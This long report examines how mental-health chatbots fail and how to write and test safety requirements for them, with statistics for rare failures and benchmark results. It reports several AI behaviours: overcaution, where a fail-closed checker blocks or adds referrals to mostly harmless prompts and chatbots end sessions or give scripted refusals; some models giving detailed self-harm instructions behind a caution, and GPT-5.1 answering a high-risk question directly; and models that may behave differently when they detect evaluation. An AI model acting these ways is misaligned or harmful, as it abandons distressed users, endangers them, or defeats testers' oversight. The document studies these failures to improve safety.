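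A chatbot's underlying model may also belong to another company, which can change it. Limbic Care's developers, for instance, don't control GPT-4. A manufacturer can help manage such changes by describing future modifications in advance, in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The agency would look at the limits on automatic updates, how the manufacturer will track performance, and how users will learn of a change.

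*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a chatbot's replies against four safety rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the content of the rules. A language model answers 15 factual questions about each exchange, such as whether the reply suggests seeing a professional. An exact text search answers a sixteenth, and ordinary code then applies the rules to the answers.

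The team revised the rules and reworded the questions, then reran the program on the same 500 borderline health prompts and replies. The share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%, almost entirely because the reworded questions led the model to give different answers. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one result. On another set of messages, the same revision raised the crisis signal's specificity from 28% to 61% but lowered its sensitivity from 94% to 83%, so a developer who checked only specificity would have considered the update an improvement.

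### Ten failures

This table is a short failure mode and effects analysis for a chatbot that has a classifier, a crisis banner and human reviewers.

| Failure | Possible cause | Consequence | How the company would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed explicit risk | The alarm threshold is too high, or the chatbot treats the conversation as fiction | Someone who plainly says they want to die gets an ordinary reply | Clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations | Two detectors that work independently |
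| Missed indirect risk | The detector learned from explicit statements or reads one message at a time | Nobody asks about the hint | Testers write varied hints, and clinicians read whole conversations | A detector that reads the whole conversation, and a low threshold for asking |
| Harmful information | The chatbot answers a dangerous question as if it were neutral | The reply makes self-harm easier | Testers probe for it, and reviewers check replies as well as messages | A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it |
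| Recognition without referral | The part that detects risk has no link to the part that offers help | The user gets sympathy but no route to a person | A program searches for alarms with no referral after them | Software that adds a referral whenever risk is confirmed |
| Wrong or dead referral | A service has closed, or the system guessed the wrong country | The user asks for help and reaches nobody | Staff regularly test every number and link | A directory by country, with a date by which staff must recheck each entry |
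| Abrupt ending | A safety rule closes the session or replaces the reply with a script | The user feels rejected and may not seek help again | A program counts sessions that end just after a disclosure | Rules that restrict content but leave the conversation open |
| Needless escalation | The detector takes a joke literally, or one threshold governs both questions and alerts | A relative gets a false or unwanted message, and the user says less next time | Reviewers record how each alert turned out | A direct question first, then human review before any alert |
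| Unread reviewer queue | Alarms outnumber staff, especially at night | Help comes too late | A clock shows the age of the oldest unread case | Backup reviewers and a fixed limit on waiting |
| Outage | The model, classifier or network stops working | The conversation breaks off, or continues without detection | Automatic test messages get no answer | Crisis contacts stored on the user's device |
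| Change of behaviour after an update | A supplier replaces the model, or a developer rewords an instruction | Any of the other failures appears or returns | Testers rerun every test and compare the results | A fixed model version, gradual release and a quick way back |

Detection and response need separate requirements because a system can get one right and the other wrong. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in its tests sometimes answered a dangerous question neutrally even though they could label it as a sign of crisis. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which sorts harmful replies into 15 patterns, likewise distinguishes "empathy without discernment" from "refusal without engagement".

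Several of the failures are omissions, which a list of forbidden content can't catch. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) counts both omissions and invented facts as types of failure. Woebot's developers tested its generative version with up to 42 invented users before the trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that it passed because none of its replies contained clinical advice, a diagnosis or offensive language. A polite reply that ignored a suicidal user would also have passed by that criterion.

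### Turning two rows into requirements

The requirement "detect indirect risk" doesn't specify what a tester should count. The two illustrative requirements below add the missing details for a text chatbot that serves adults and teenagers. They don't come from any existing standard.

| | Missed indirect risk | Abrupt ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggering condition** | The user's messages, read together, contain a hint of suicidal thoughts but no direct statement. At least two of three clinicians, working separately, must see the hint. | The user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-injury or severe distress, and a safety rule prevents the chatbot from providing something they asked for. |
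| **Required behaviour** | The chatbot mentions what the user wrote and asks directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. If the answer is yes or unclear, it asks about intent and timing and offers a crisis service that operates in the user's country. | The chatbot acknowledges the disclosure, says what it can't provide, explains that the limit comes from its design, and invites the user to go on talking. |
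| **Forbidden behaviour** | It answers only the practical question, or alerts a third person because of the hint alone. | It closes or locks the session, replies with only a phone number or a scripted notice, blames the user, or provides the dangerous content after all. |
| **Time limit** | The question comes in the first reply after the hint. If the hint builds up over several messages, the question comes in the first reply after the message that makes it recognisable. | All the required steps come in the same reply as the refusal. The session stays open until the user leaves. |
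| **Population and languages** | Adults and teenagers, with separate results for each, in every language the company offers. Native speakers write the test conversations. | The same groups and languages. People who have met a refusal while in distress help to write the test conversations. |
| **Unit of counting** | One conversation. It fails if the chatbot leaves out a required step or does something forbidden in any of several repeated runs. | One conversation that contains a refusal after a disclosure. A single bad refusal fails the whole conversation. |
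| **Evidence of compliance** | Outside clinicians score the released version on conversations its developers have never seen. They also read a monthly sample of real conversations that raised no alarm, with users' consent. | Clinicians and people with experience of suicidal thoughts rate the refusals without knowing which version produced them. Logs show that no safety rule closed a session. |

Each requirement also needs a limit on how many conversations may fail, which depends on how much testing a company can do.

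Two of three clinicians must agree on the hint because people interpret even a short rule differently. When Lyu and colleagues' two trainees first marked 19 messages, they agreed least about when a reply must contain a crisis resource (kappa 0.51). They disagreed, for example, over whether "harm to self" included non-suicidal self-injury. One trainee decided in writing that it did, and the team added this to the rule. Without that exercise, developers might each have interpreted the rule differently.

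A precise rule can still be wrong. Lyu and colleagues' rule accepts only 988 or 911 as a crisis resource, so it would block a reply that correctly gave a British user the Samaritans' number. Their rule against giving targets to people with eating disorders also blocks a reply that mentions a calorie target to warn against it. The team used a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to verify seven properties of the rules, and separately checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. These checks can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they suit the user or that the language model has described the conversation correctly.

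The evidence of compliance relies on people because automated graders can misapply even a simple rule. Lyu and colleagues gave the four rules to a language model and asked it to judge replies directly. Of 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, it wrongly faulted 55 for having no crisis resource. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55. A text search can answer that question with less computing and without error. The grader did better than the rule-based program at judging whether a message called for a crisis resource. It wrongly required one for 28% of the messages that didn't, compared with 48% for the program.

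### Lists that already exist

*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a list of yes-or-no items drawn from 43 papers published up to 2023. Under "Emergency Situations", the chatbot should detect emergency language and respond appropriately, avoid making things up in unfamiliar situations, and guide people at high risk to emergency services. A developer could tick all three items for a chatbot that misses half of its suicidal users, because they don't define "appropriately", set a time limit or specify a test.

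Some items can also conflict. The checklist includes preventing overreliance, but also building rapport over time, engaging users proactively and using a human-like tone where appropriate. It has no rule for which takes priority when a lonely person starts to depend on the chatbot. When Haran and colleagues tried the checklist on Woebot, they found that yes-or-no answers couldn't capture empathy or transparency and suggested a five-point scale for such items. They call the checklist preliminary and don't claim to have reviewed the literature rigorously.

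Olisaeloka and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, catalogue what developers built. Their review is more useful for choosing controls than for defining failures, because the 21 studies it covers left so much out. None defined an adverse event, the usual medical term for a harmful occurrence during treatment, and only two described a formal process for monitoring such events. Woebot's trial recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but without a definition nobody can compare that count with another product's. The studies also seldom reported how accurate their crisis detectors were. Five excluded people with suicidal ideation, so they provide little evidence about the most serious failures.

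Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues classify the user's situation. Their taxonomy has six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, problems with drugs or alcohol (including withdrawal), and risk-taking. A seventh label means no crisis. The team consisted of AI researchers, psychologists, practitioners, and academics who have had mental health problems. They added risk-taking after noticing that the first version of the taxonomy had no place for it. They also described harmful, insufficient and exemplary replies for each kind of crisis, which brings the taxonomy closer to a requirement than the other two lists.

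The boundaries between the categories are uncertain. Four experts who labelled 206 messages agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. Each message gets a single label, so a message from someone who is both suicidal and in alcohol withdrawal can be recorded under only one category. Suicidal ideation also has just one label, whether the person has a vague wish to be dead or plans to act tonight, although the two call for different time limits. The taxonomy has no separate category for psychosis, eating disorders or abuse by another person. Because it describes only what the user wrote, it can't represent failures such as a disconnected phone number or a queue that nobody reads.

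Older advice is even less useful for language models. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations* (Nieminen, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications but excluded chatbots that use a generative model to write their replies.

### When the system is unsure

Lyu and colleagues' program is what engineers call "fail-closed". If the language model can't determine whether someone is in crisis, the program treats them as if they are. If the model can't determine how distressed they are, the program treats them as highly distressed. Of the replies to 500 borderline prompts, the program left only 56 unchanged, added a line suggesting professional help to 364 and blocked 80. The prompts came from a collection designed to catch excessive caution, and most of them were probably harmless.

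The researchers calculated how two other policies would have handled the same answers. If the program had ignored every uncertain fact, it would have left 471 replies unchanged, added the line to five and blocked 24. If it had sent every uncertain case to a human, it would have sent 431 of the 500. After seeing these results, the two trainees chose to keep the cautious policy, though the researchers have no evidence that it catches any crisis the others would miss. The researchers consider the program unready for users.

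The questions may have caused some of the doubt, because they left unclear whether the model should answer "none" or "can't tell" when a message contained no sign of distress. Nearly all the added referral lines came from "can't tell" answers about distress or daily functioning. A specification should define when to use each answer.

The program also assesses a single exchange and, unlike a chatbot, can't ask the user anything. Asking about suicide doesn't seem to do harm, so a chatbot should normally ask when the risk is unclear, instead of triggering a block or an alert. If the answer doesn't settle the question, the chatbot can offer a crisis line and keep talking, and if the product has a reviewer, that person can read the conversation. TeaBot, another chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, declines to classify a user's thought when its confidence is too low. That is sensible for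 avoiding mislabelled thinking errors, but a chatbot that simply stayed silent about possible suicide risk would miss a case.

### When a part stops working

If the classifier stops working, the system must not record the missing result as "no risk". It can switch to a second detector, keep crisis contacts on the screen and have the chatbot ask about suicide more readily. The system should delay new conversations until the classifier is working again and let current ones continue with these precautions. Shutting down every conversation would prevent undetected risk, but it would also cut people off in the middle of a disclosure.

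If the language model doesn't reply within a few seconds, the app should explain that the fault is technical and show crisis contacts. This message needs to be stored on the device so that it works without the model or the network. Otherwise, someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may think the silence is a response to what they said.

An overloaded review team is harder to spot, because everything looks normal to the user. When a case reaches its time limit, the system should pass it to a backup reviewer, tell the user that nobody has read it yet, and repeat the ways to reach someone directly. It could also alert the user's chosen contact without a review, but many of those alerts would be false. The user should decide whether to allow unreviewed alerts when naming the contact.

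Engineers can test these rules by switching off one part at a time during a simulated crisis and checking what the user would see.

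## How rare must failures be, and how much testing would show it?

No finite number of tests can show that a failure is impossible, so a requirement has to state how rare the failure must be. There is no agreed number. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study by the mental health company Spring Health, notes that there are no universal standards for deciding whether a chatbot is safe. Clinicians, lawyers and developers have proposed standards that differ mainly in what they compare the chatbot with.

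### Proof before use

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the law professor Henry Greely argues that makers of a risky new product should have to prove it safe and effective before it is allowed outside research. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to control but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, too many people have an interest in keeping it. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, in the same publication, wants AI to face the same rules as any other treatment.

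John Torous, a psychiatrist who advises the FDA, took a similar position at the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). He said the greatest risk is that someone dies because a chatbot gave wrong information, and that regulators should assume this worst case for each chatbot until there is proof that it won't happen.

This standard suits a new purpose-built product better than ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already use. Meeting it can also be expensive. Woebot founder Alison Darcy describes a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, a head of monitoring with a doctorate, and a large supporting staff. She warns that when doing the right thing costs too much and takes too long, developers may behave as if no rules applied to them.

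A trial with a few hundred participants can show that a chatbot relieves depression, but it can't rule out a fault that affects one person in ten thousand. The psychologist Jessica Jackson, another FDA adviser, pointed out that developers often exclude people with severe or multiple problems from trials, although these people may later use the product. She asked that developers exclude fewer people and report how often their products miss danger.

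### No worse than a clinician

Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told the committee that nobody should expect these systems to be perfect. He compared them with self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers, and said that human clinicians don't all provide the best evidence-based treatment either. Darcy worries that people hold AI to "different, higher standards than any other health intervention". Jacobson wants randomised trials of both safety and benefit, and neither he nor Darcy is asking for leniency. They argue that keeping a chatbot from patients also does harm if it fails less often than the available clinicians.

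To apply this standard, a tester needs to know how often clinicians fail at the same task. Many of the published figures measure something else. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study in which clinicians' predictions of who would die by suicide were no better than chance, which a chatbot could match by guessing. *The prevalence of suicidal ideation and depression among primary care patients* reports that physicians at 10 of 15 South Korean clinics did not recognise suicidal ideation among their patients. But the patients had disclosed it in a survey, and may never have mentioned it to the physician.

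Crisis lines offer a closer comparison. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, 26% of counsellors at a telephone service that didn't require them to ask about suicide said they never ask concrete questions about it, or ask only if the caller brings it up. Other studies, which monitored calls or surveyed callers, found that counsellors assessed the risk in only 50 to 60% of contacts, even where the rules required it. A chatbot that asked about suicide in 70% of the conversations that called for it would do better than those counsellors but still fail to ask in the other 30%.

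*Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* notes that unstructured judgements of suicide risk vary between clinicians, and that the same clinician's judgements vary too. A developer who promises to do "no worse than a clinician" therefore has to say whether this means an average clinician or a good one.

In the most direct comparison so far, an experiment by Moore and colleagues, therapists outperformed every chatbot, but only 16 therapists took part and they answered just ten isolated messages. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, also in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, has proposed a more systematic method: describe how people do the clinical task now, how the AI tool would do it and how the tool could fail, then compare the two. For missed suicide risk, clinicians and chatbots would respond to the same varied set of conversations, and raters would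 score the replies without knowing who wrote them. Until this is done on a large scale, nobody can use clinicians' performance to set a pass mark for chatbots.

### Better than the help a person would otherwise get

Many people who talk to a chatbot have no clinician. Andrew Trister, of Alphabet's health company Verily, told the committee that offering a bot to someone who would otherwise get nothing is very different from requiring it to be "superhuman". Insel similarly reasons that some chatbot users will die by suicide, as some people in therapy do, and asks whether chatbots make things better or worse.

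Some evidence suggests that chatbots reach people whom other services don't. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) points out that many suicidal people forgo professional help but will talk to a chatbot, and that some say ChatGPT saved their life. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT has responded harmfully to others. Darcy reports that patients at a New Jersey health system followed up with Woebot about four times as often as they completed ordinary referrals. These early data come from Woebot's own company, though, and measure use rather than safety.

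Someone who confides in ChatGPT might otherwise have told a friend, so the alternative to a chatbot isn't always going without support. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the committee should first ask why people with serious diagnoses refuse standard care, instead of filling the gap with a worrying substitute. Derrick Hull, who leads research at Slingshot AI, which sells a wellness chatbot, argued at the same meeting that the benefits of access outweigh any remaining risk for wellness chatbots that follow existing guidance.

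A randomised trial could test this claim, but the result would depend on the comparison group. The neurologist Ray Dorsey objected to using people on waiting lists, which he said exaggerates the benefit. Torous suggested comparisons including other digital tools, no treatment, and a chatbot that talks about the weather. Rare outcomes would be hard to measure even in a well-designed trial. To detect that a chatbot had halved an outcome that normally affects one person in 1,000, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level).

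An average benefit can also hide an avoidable harm. Suppose a chatbot comforts 999 users and encourages the thousandth to die. It may do more good than harm overall, but that doesn't justify leaving a fault the developer can fix.

### Stricter than for a clinician

Therapists need training and a licence, and they can lose the licence. Moore and colleagues observe that chatbots with neither are already talking to millions of people. Researchers quoted in IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards* say that no established regulatory framework applies when an AI counsellor breaks ethical rules. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy pointed out in 2026 that a model has no personal stake in the outcome, however much a patient tells it.

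This is a good argument for demanding more evidence. Nobody tests a new therapist on thousands of suicidal patients, partly because supervision and the threat of losing a licence provide some protection. Chatbot developers face lawsuits, but Trister told the committee that the organisation deploying a tool, not its developer, currently carries the risk, and that developers have nothing like malpractice insurance. The psychologist Patricia Areán suggested a form of credentialing in which reviewers would keep checking transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with volunteers or actors playing patients.

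The scale of a chatbot's use does not by itself show that it must fail less often than clinicians do. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent when using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT failed 1% of them, 12,000 people a week would get a bad response, and if it failed one in 10,000, 120 would. But 12,000 would also get a bad response if the same people saw thousands of clinicians who each failed 1% of their patients.

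Clinicians and chatbots differ in the pattern of their failures. One clinician's bad habit affects that clinician's patients, while an update that makes a chatbot misread a common phrase affects everyone who uses the phrase until somebody notices. Dorsey asked who would report such harm if no doctor is involved. But a single correction can also reach every user at once. Scale is therefore a stronger reason to monitor rapidly and test repeatedly than to require any particular failure rate.

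Strict requirements can also backfire. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that fear of lawsuits would push companies to offer 988 at any mention of distress, or to refuse to discuss mental health at all. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* adds that liability discourages investment in better detection. Both are opinion pieces, but the incentive is plausible if the law punishes only failing to detect danger. Companies would have less reason to respond this way if the standard also counted ending conversations abruptly and making needless referrals as failures.

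### Failures out of how many?

A failure rate means little without its denominator, the number of opportunities the chatbot had to fail. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million conversations were risk-bearing, and the detector missed 75 of them. Suppose the million conversations contained 20 million messages and came from 250,000 people, and each missed case involved a different person.

| Denominator | Calculation | Failure rate |
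|---|---|---|
| Messages | 75 / 20,000,000 | about 1 in 267,000 |
| Conversations | 75 / 1,000,000 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| Users | 75 / 250,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Risk-bearing conversations | 75 / 1,500 | 1 in 20 |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these rates. If its specification allowed one failure in 10,000 conversations, this detector would pass even though it misses 5% of the people it is meant to detect.

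Missed cases should be divided by the number of conversations that involve risk, false alarms by the number that don't, and abrupt endings by the number of refusals that followed a disclosure. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, counts this way. Chatbots given no special instructions about teenagers missed indirect suicide risk in 225 of the 435 cases where that criterion applied, or 52%. A rate per user is still useful for estimating how many people a fault affects.

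A count of risk-bearing conversations has to include the ones the system missed. If a company counts only the conversations its own detector flagged, missed cases disappear from both the failures and the total. The choice of total matters even in a careful audit. Stamatis and colleagues found three failures in their audit of Ash, which is 0.015% of the conversations they sampled but 0.38% of those an automated grader had flagged.

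### The rule of three

Suppose that a chatbot goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

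*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and advise using it only for more than 30 cases.

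Testers need about 30,000 risk-bearing conversations without a failure to show that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of them. If they see even one failure, they need more conversations to support the same claim.

| Claim (95% confidence) | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
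| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If 0.15% of a general-purpose chatbot's conversations contain risk, a company would have to search 20 million conversations to find 30,000 that do. If 4% of a purpose-built chatbot's conversations contain risk, it would have to search 750,000. Clinicians who spent ten minutes on each of the 30,000 would need 5,000 hours, not counting the search.

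Simulated patients and automated graders reduce the cost of testing, but grader errors weaken the result. If the grader detects only half of all failures, *n* trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate, not 3/*n*. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the FDA's committee, cautioned that models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated, so a test with no failures might not reflect their usual behaviour.

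The same problem affects reports of zero harm in real use. Darcy writes that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that her company detected no serious adverse events. The rule of three would give an upper bound of one serious event per 500,000 users. But the company relied on user reports, surveys and reviews of worrying conversations, and someone who died or stopped using the app might appear in none of these. Among so many people, some would probably have been hospitalised or died for reasons unrelated to Woebot. The bound applies only to events the company would have detected, and nobody knows what share of all serious events that is.

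Testers can also apply the rule to the wrong denominator. Stamatis and colleagues found no missed cases in a random sample of 600 conversations, which gives an upper bound on missed cases of 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 contained risk, and the exact calculation for six trials gives an upper bound of about 39% of conversations that contain risk.

The rule also ignores what testers knew beforehand. A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer this approach because a cautious upper bound can mislead someone who later treats it as the best estimate when making a decision. They think it "better to be candid than conservative". For a chatbot, though, a company could choose an optimistic prior based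 on its previous model. A company that uses one should publish it and also report the result without it.

### Why a hundred runs of one prompt are not a hundred tests

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Repeated runs of one prompt show how consistently the chatbot answers it, but they reveal very little about other prompts.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 six questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, 100 times each. The model gave 82 direct answers, 81 of them to the same question. Without that question, the researchers would have counted one direct answer in 500 and concluded that the problem was rare. Running the other five questions another thousand times wouldn't have shown them how often the model answered the sixth.

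Small changes to a situation can also affect how often chatbots fail. *SAFE-Teen* compared conversations that differed in only one feature. When the simulated teenager declined help from other people, the chatbots' rate of failing to address the teenager's dependence on AI rose by an average of 17.6 percentage points. When the chatbots had instructions about teenagers, the rise was only 1.6 points. A test in which every simulated teenager accepted help would have missed most of this weakness.

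Statisticians can estimate how much evidence repeated runs provide. If each prompt gets *m* runs, and ρ measures how similar the results for one prompt tend to be (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

effective number of trials = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose testers run 300 prompts 100 times each, for 30,000 runs, and see no failures. If ρ is 0, the bound is one in 10,000. If ρ is 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is about one in 900. If every prompt either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1, the runs are equivalent to 300 independent trials, and the bound is one in 100. Testers can't estimate ρ from runs with no failures, so they would have to take it from earlier tests.

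Testers who want to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore need close to 30,000 different situations, and a few runs of each to catch inconsistent answers. Changing only the name or age in one template doesn't make the situations different enough. The bound applies only to the kinds of people and language the testers sampled.

### Many encounters with one person

A person in distress may return to the chatbot again and again. If it handles each encounter correctly with probability 99%, and the encounters are independent, the probability that it handles ten in a row correctly is

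0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

So about one person in ten would experience at least one failure. After 69 encounters, the chance of no failure is about 50%. To give someone a 99% chance of ten encounters without a failure, the chatbot would need a 99.9% pass rate in each.

Encounters with the same person are probably not independent, because people tend to express themselves in similar ways each time. If 100 people have ten encounters each and the chatbot fails ten times in total, the failures might be spread over ten people, or they might all happen to one man whose slang the chatbot doesn't understand. The failure rate per encounter is 1% either way, but in the second case the chatbot fails him every time. A company should therefore also report how many users experienced any failure, and how many had more than one.

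### Two detectors, or one detector twice

Developers often add a second detector to catch what the first one misses. Suppose that one misses 10% of risk-bearing conversations and the other misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5% of them. If the second detector misses only conversations that the first also misses, both miss 5%, and the first detector adds nothing. Among the 1,500 risk-bearing conversations in the earlier example, that is the difference between about 8 missed cases and 75.

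The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

To find the last term, a company has to test the second detector on cases that the first one missed. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same cases, while detectors that work in different ways may have fewer misses in common. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, explained it to Ash, and later used only the code. The safety classifier didn't flag those later messages, but Ash still had the explanation from earlier in the conversation and offered crisis resources.

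Adding parts helps only when any one of them can prevent the failure. In other parts of the system, every step has to work. If the system detects 95% of cases and shows a working number in 98% of those, and a person answers 90% of the calls, only about 84% of people at risk reach anyone (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90), even if every user who is shown a working number calls it.

A company might test each detector separately, see no failures, and multiply the two upper bounds from the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the bounds this way compounds their pessimism. But if the detectors tend to miss the same people, multiplying can make the system look much safer than it is. It is simpler to test the complete system and count the people every detector missed.

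### What "flawless" can mean in practice

No one can prove that a chatbot will never fail, but a company can refuse to tolerate certain failures. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), Ryan McBain, who studies chatbots at RAND, suggests that at minimum a chatbot must never explain how to die by suicide, how to write a suicide note or how to cut oneself. The list should also include encouraging someone to die and blaming them for abuse. These failures are easy to recognise, and a chatbot can help other users without committing them.

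Under zero tolerance, a single confirmed instance of a named failure would block a release or, if the product is already in use, require an immediate correction. With 30,000 varied trials, a version that commits such a failure once in 10,000 trials would have a 5% chance of passing. A version that commits it one-tenth as often would still fail the test about a quarter of the time, so developers would sometimes have to delay a good release to fix a very rare fault.

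Missed hints, needless referrals and clumsy refusals are harder to eliminate, because even clinicians disagree about some of them. For these, a specification can set an upper bound, such as one missed hint in 100 conversations that involve risk. Showing that the chatbot meets this bound takes about 300 different test situations if none fails, which a small company can manage. A company with millions of users can afford the testing needed to show a much lower rate, and one failure in 100 would affect far more of its users. Clinicians' performance on the same conversations could be a better target once researchers have measured it. Comparing a chatbot with no help at all can inform the decision to offer one, but it shouldn't excuse a failure that the developer knows how to prevent.

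Any change to the model, its instructions or its classifiers can make earlier test results obsolete. McBain had found it reassuring that chatbots uniformly declined to answer the very high-risk questions in his team's set. When Stamatis and colleagues later ran the same six questions, GPT-5 never answered any directly, GPT-5.1 answered one of them directly in 81 of 100 runs, and GPT-5.2 gave one direct answer in 600 runs. A company that had tested only GPT-5 would not have known about the change in GPT-5.1. The team tested the models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so users may not have seen the same change.

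A new version therefore needs its own trials. If a company changes its chatbot every month and can collect only 3,000 independent risk-bearing trials in that time, it can show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each version, but not below one in 10,000. It can update less often, test more, or accept the weaker claim. Jacobson thinks human experts should ultimately evaluate updates before release, but that the FDA couldn't keep up if it did this itself. He would have developers run the evaluations while the FDA audits their process and monitors the products in use.

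## What do tests with single messages show?

The cheapest way to run thousands of trials is to send a chatbot one message, grade the reply and start again with a fresh conversation. In these tests, most of the recent general-purpose chatbots seldom give a dangerous reply to a message that plainly describes a crisis, although some models do so far more often than others. However, a chatbot can score well by refusing to talk, and a model that scores well in its maker's own app can do badly in another company's product.

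### Replies to messages about a crisis

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gathered about 239,600 messages from 12 public datasets, which included counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. They drew 2,252 at random. Four experts labelled 206 of these, and GPT-4o mini sorted the other 2,046 into the team's six crisis categories or "no crisis". The model put 60% under no crisis, 19% under suicidal ideation and 7% under self-harm.

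Five models each answered every message three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini graded all 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria the team had written for each kind of crisis.

| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.9% |
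| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.5% |

The first column understates the danger because most of the messages did not involve a crisis. A quarter of the messages were about suicidal ideation, self-harm or risk-taking, and they drew about nine in ten of Grok's harmful replies. Many of these replies began with a caution, such as advice to contact a professional, and then gave detailed instructions. A program that only checked for a referral would have passed them.

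GPT-4o mini was rarely harmful, but 27% of its replies about suicidal ideation got a middling grade. In these replies, it typically said it was sorry but couldn't provide the help the person needed, and suggested a professional. A test that counted only harmful replies would not detect this weakness. The models also tended to give American helplines, although the researchers ran the test outside the United States.

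The grading is accurate enough to separate Grok from the others, but probably not to rank the models with the lowest rates. In a check against two human experts, GPT-4o mini's grade was within one point of the human grade for 84% of replies, compared with 95% between the two experts. GPT-4o mini also graded its own replies, but their average grade was the lowest of the five models, so there was no obvious bias in its own favour.

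A more serious problem is that the same model both labeled the messages and graded the replies. If it labeled a crisis as an ordinary message, it graded the reply by the criteria for ordinary messages, so a reply that missed the crisis could get full marks. Its labels differed from the experts' mostly on anxiety and risk-taking, and seldom on suicidal thoughts.

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same categories and five-point scale as part of a broader test of 12 models, six of them specialised for mental health. The specialised models conversed reasonably well but had pronounced weaknesses in situations involving risk.

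### Emergencies and cases that can wait

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage rates it as more urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the study. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs two of the researchers, but the study did not include its Copilot assistant.

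Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four short case descriptions (vignettes), one for each level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each vignette into a message from the person concerned or from someone else, such as a relative. The chatbots then had to choose the level of urgency for each message.

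| Correct level | Correct choices | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | not possible | 6% |

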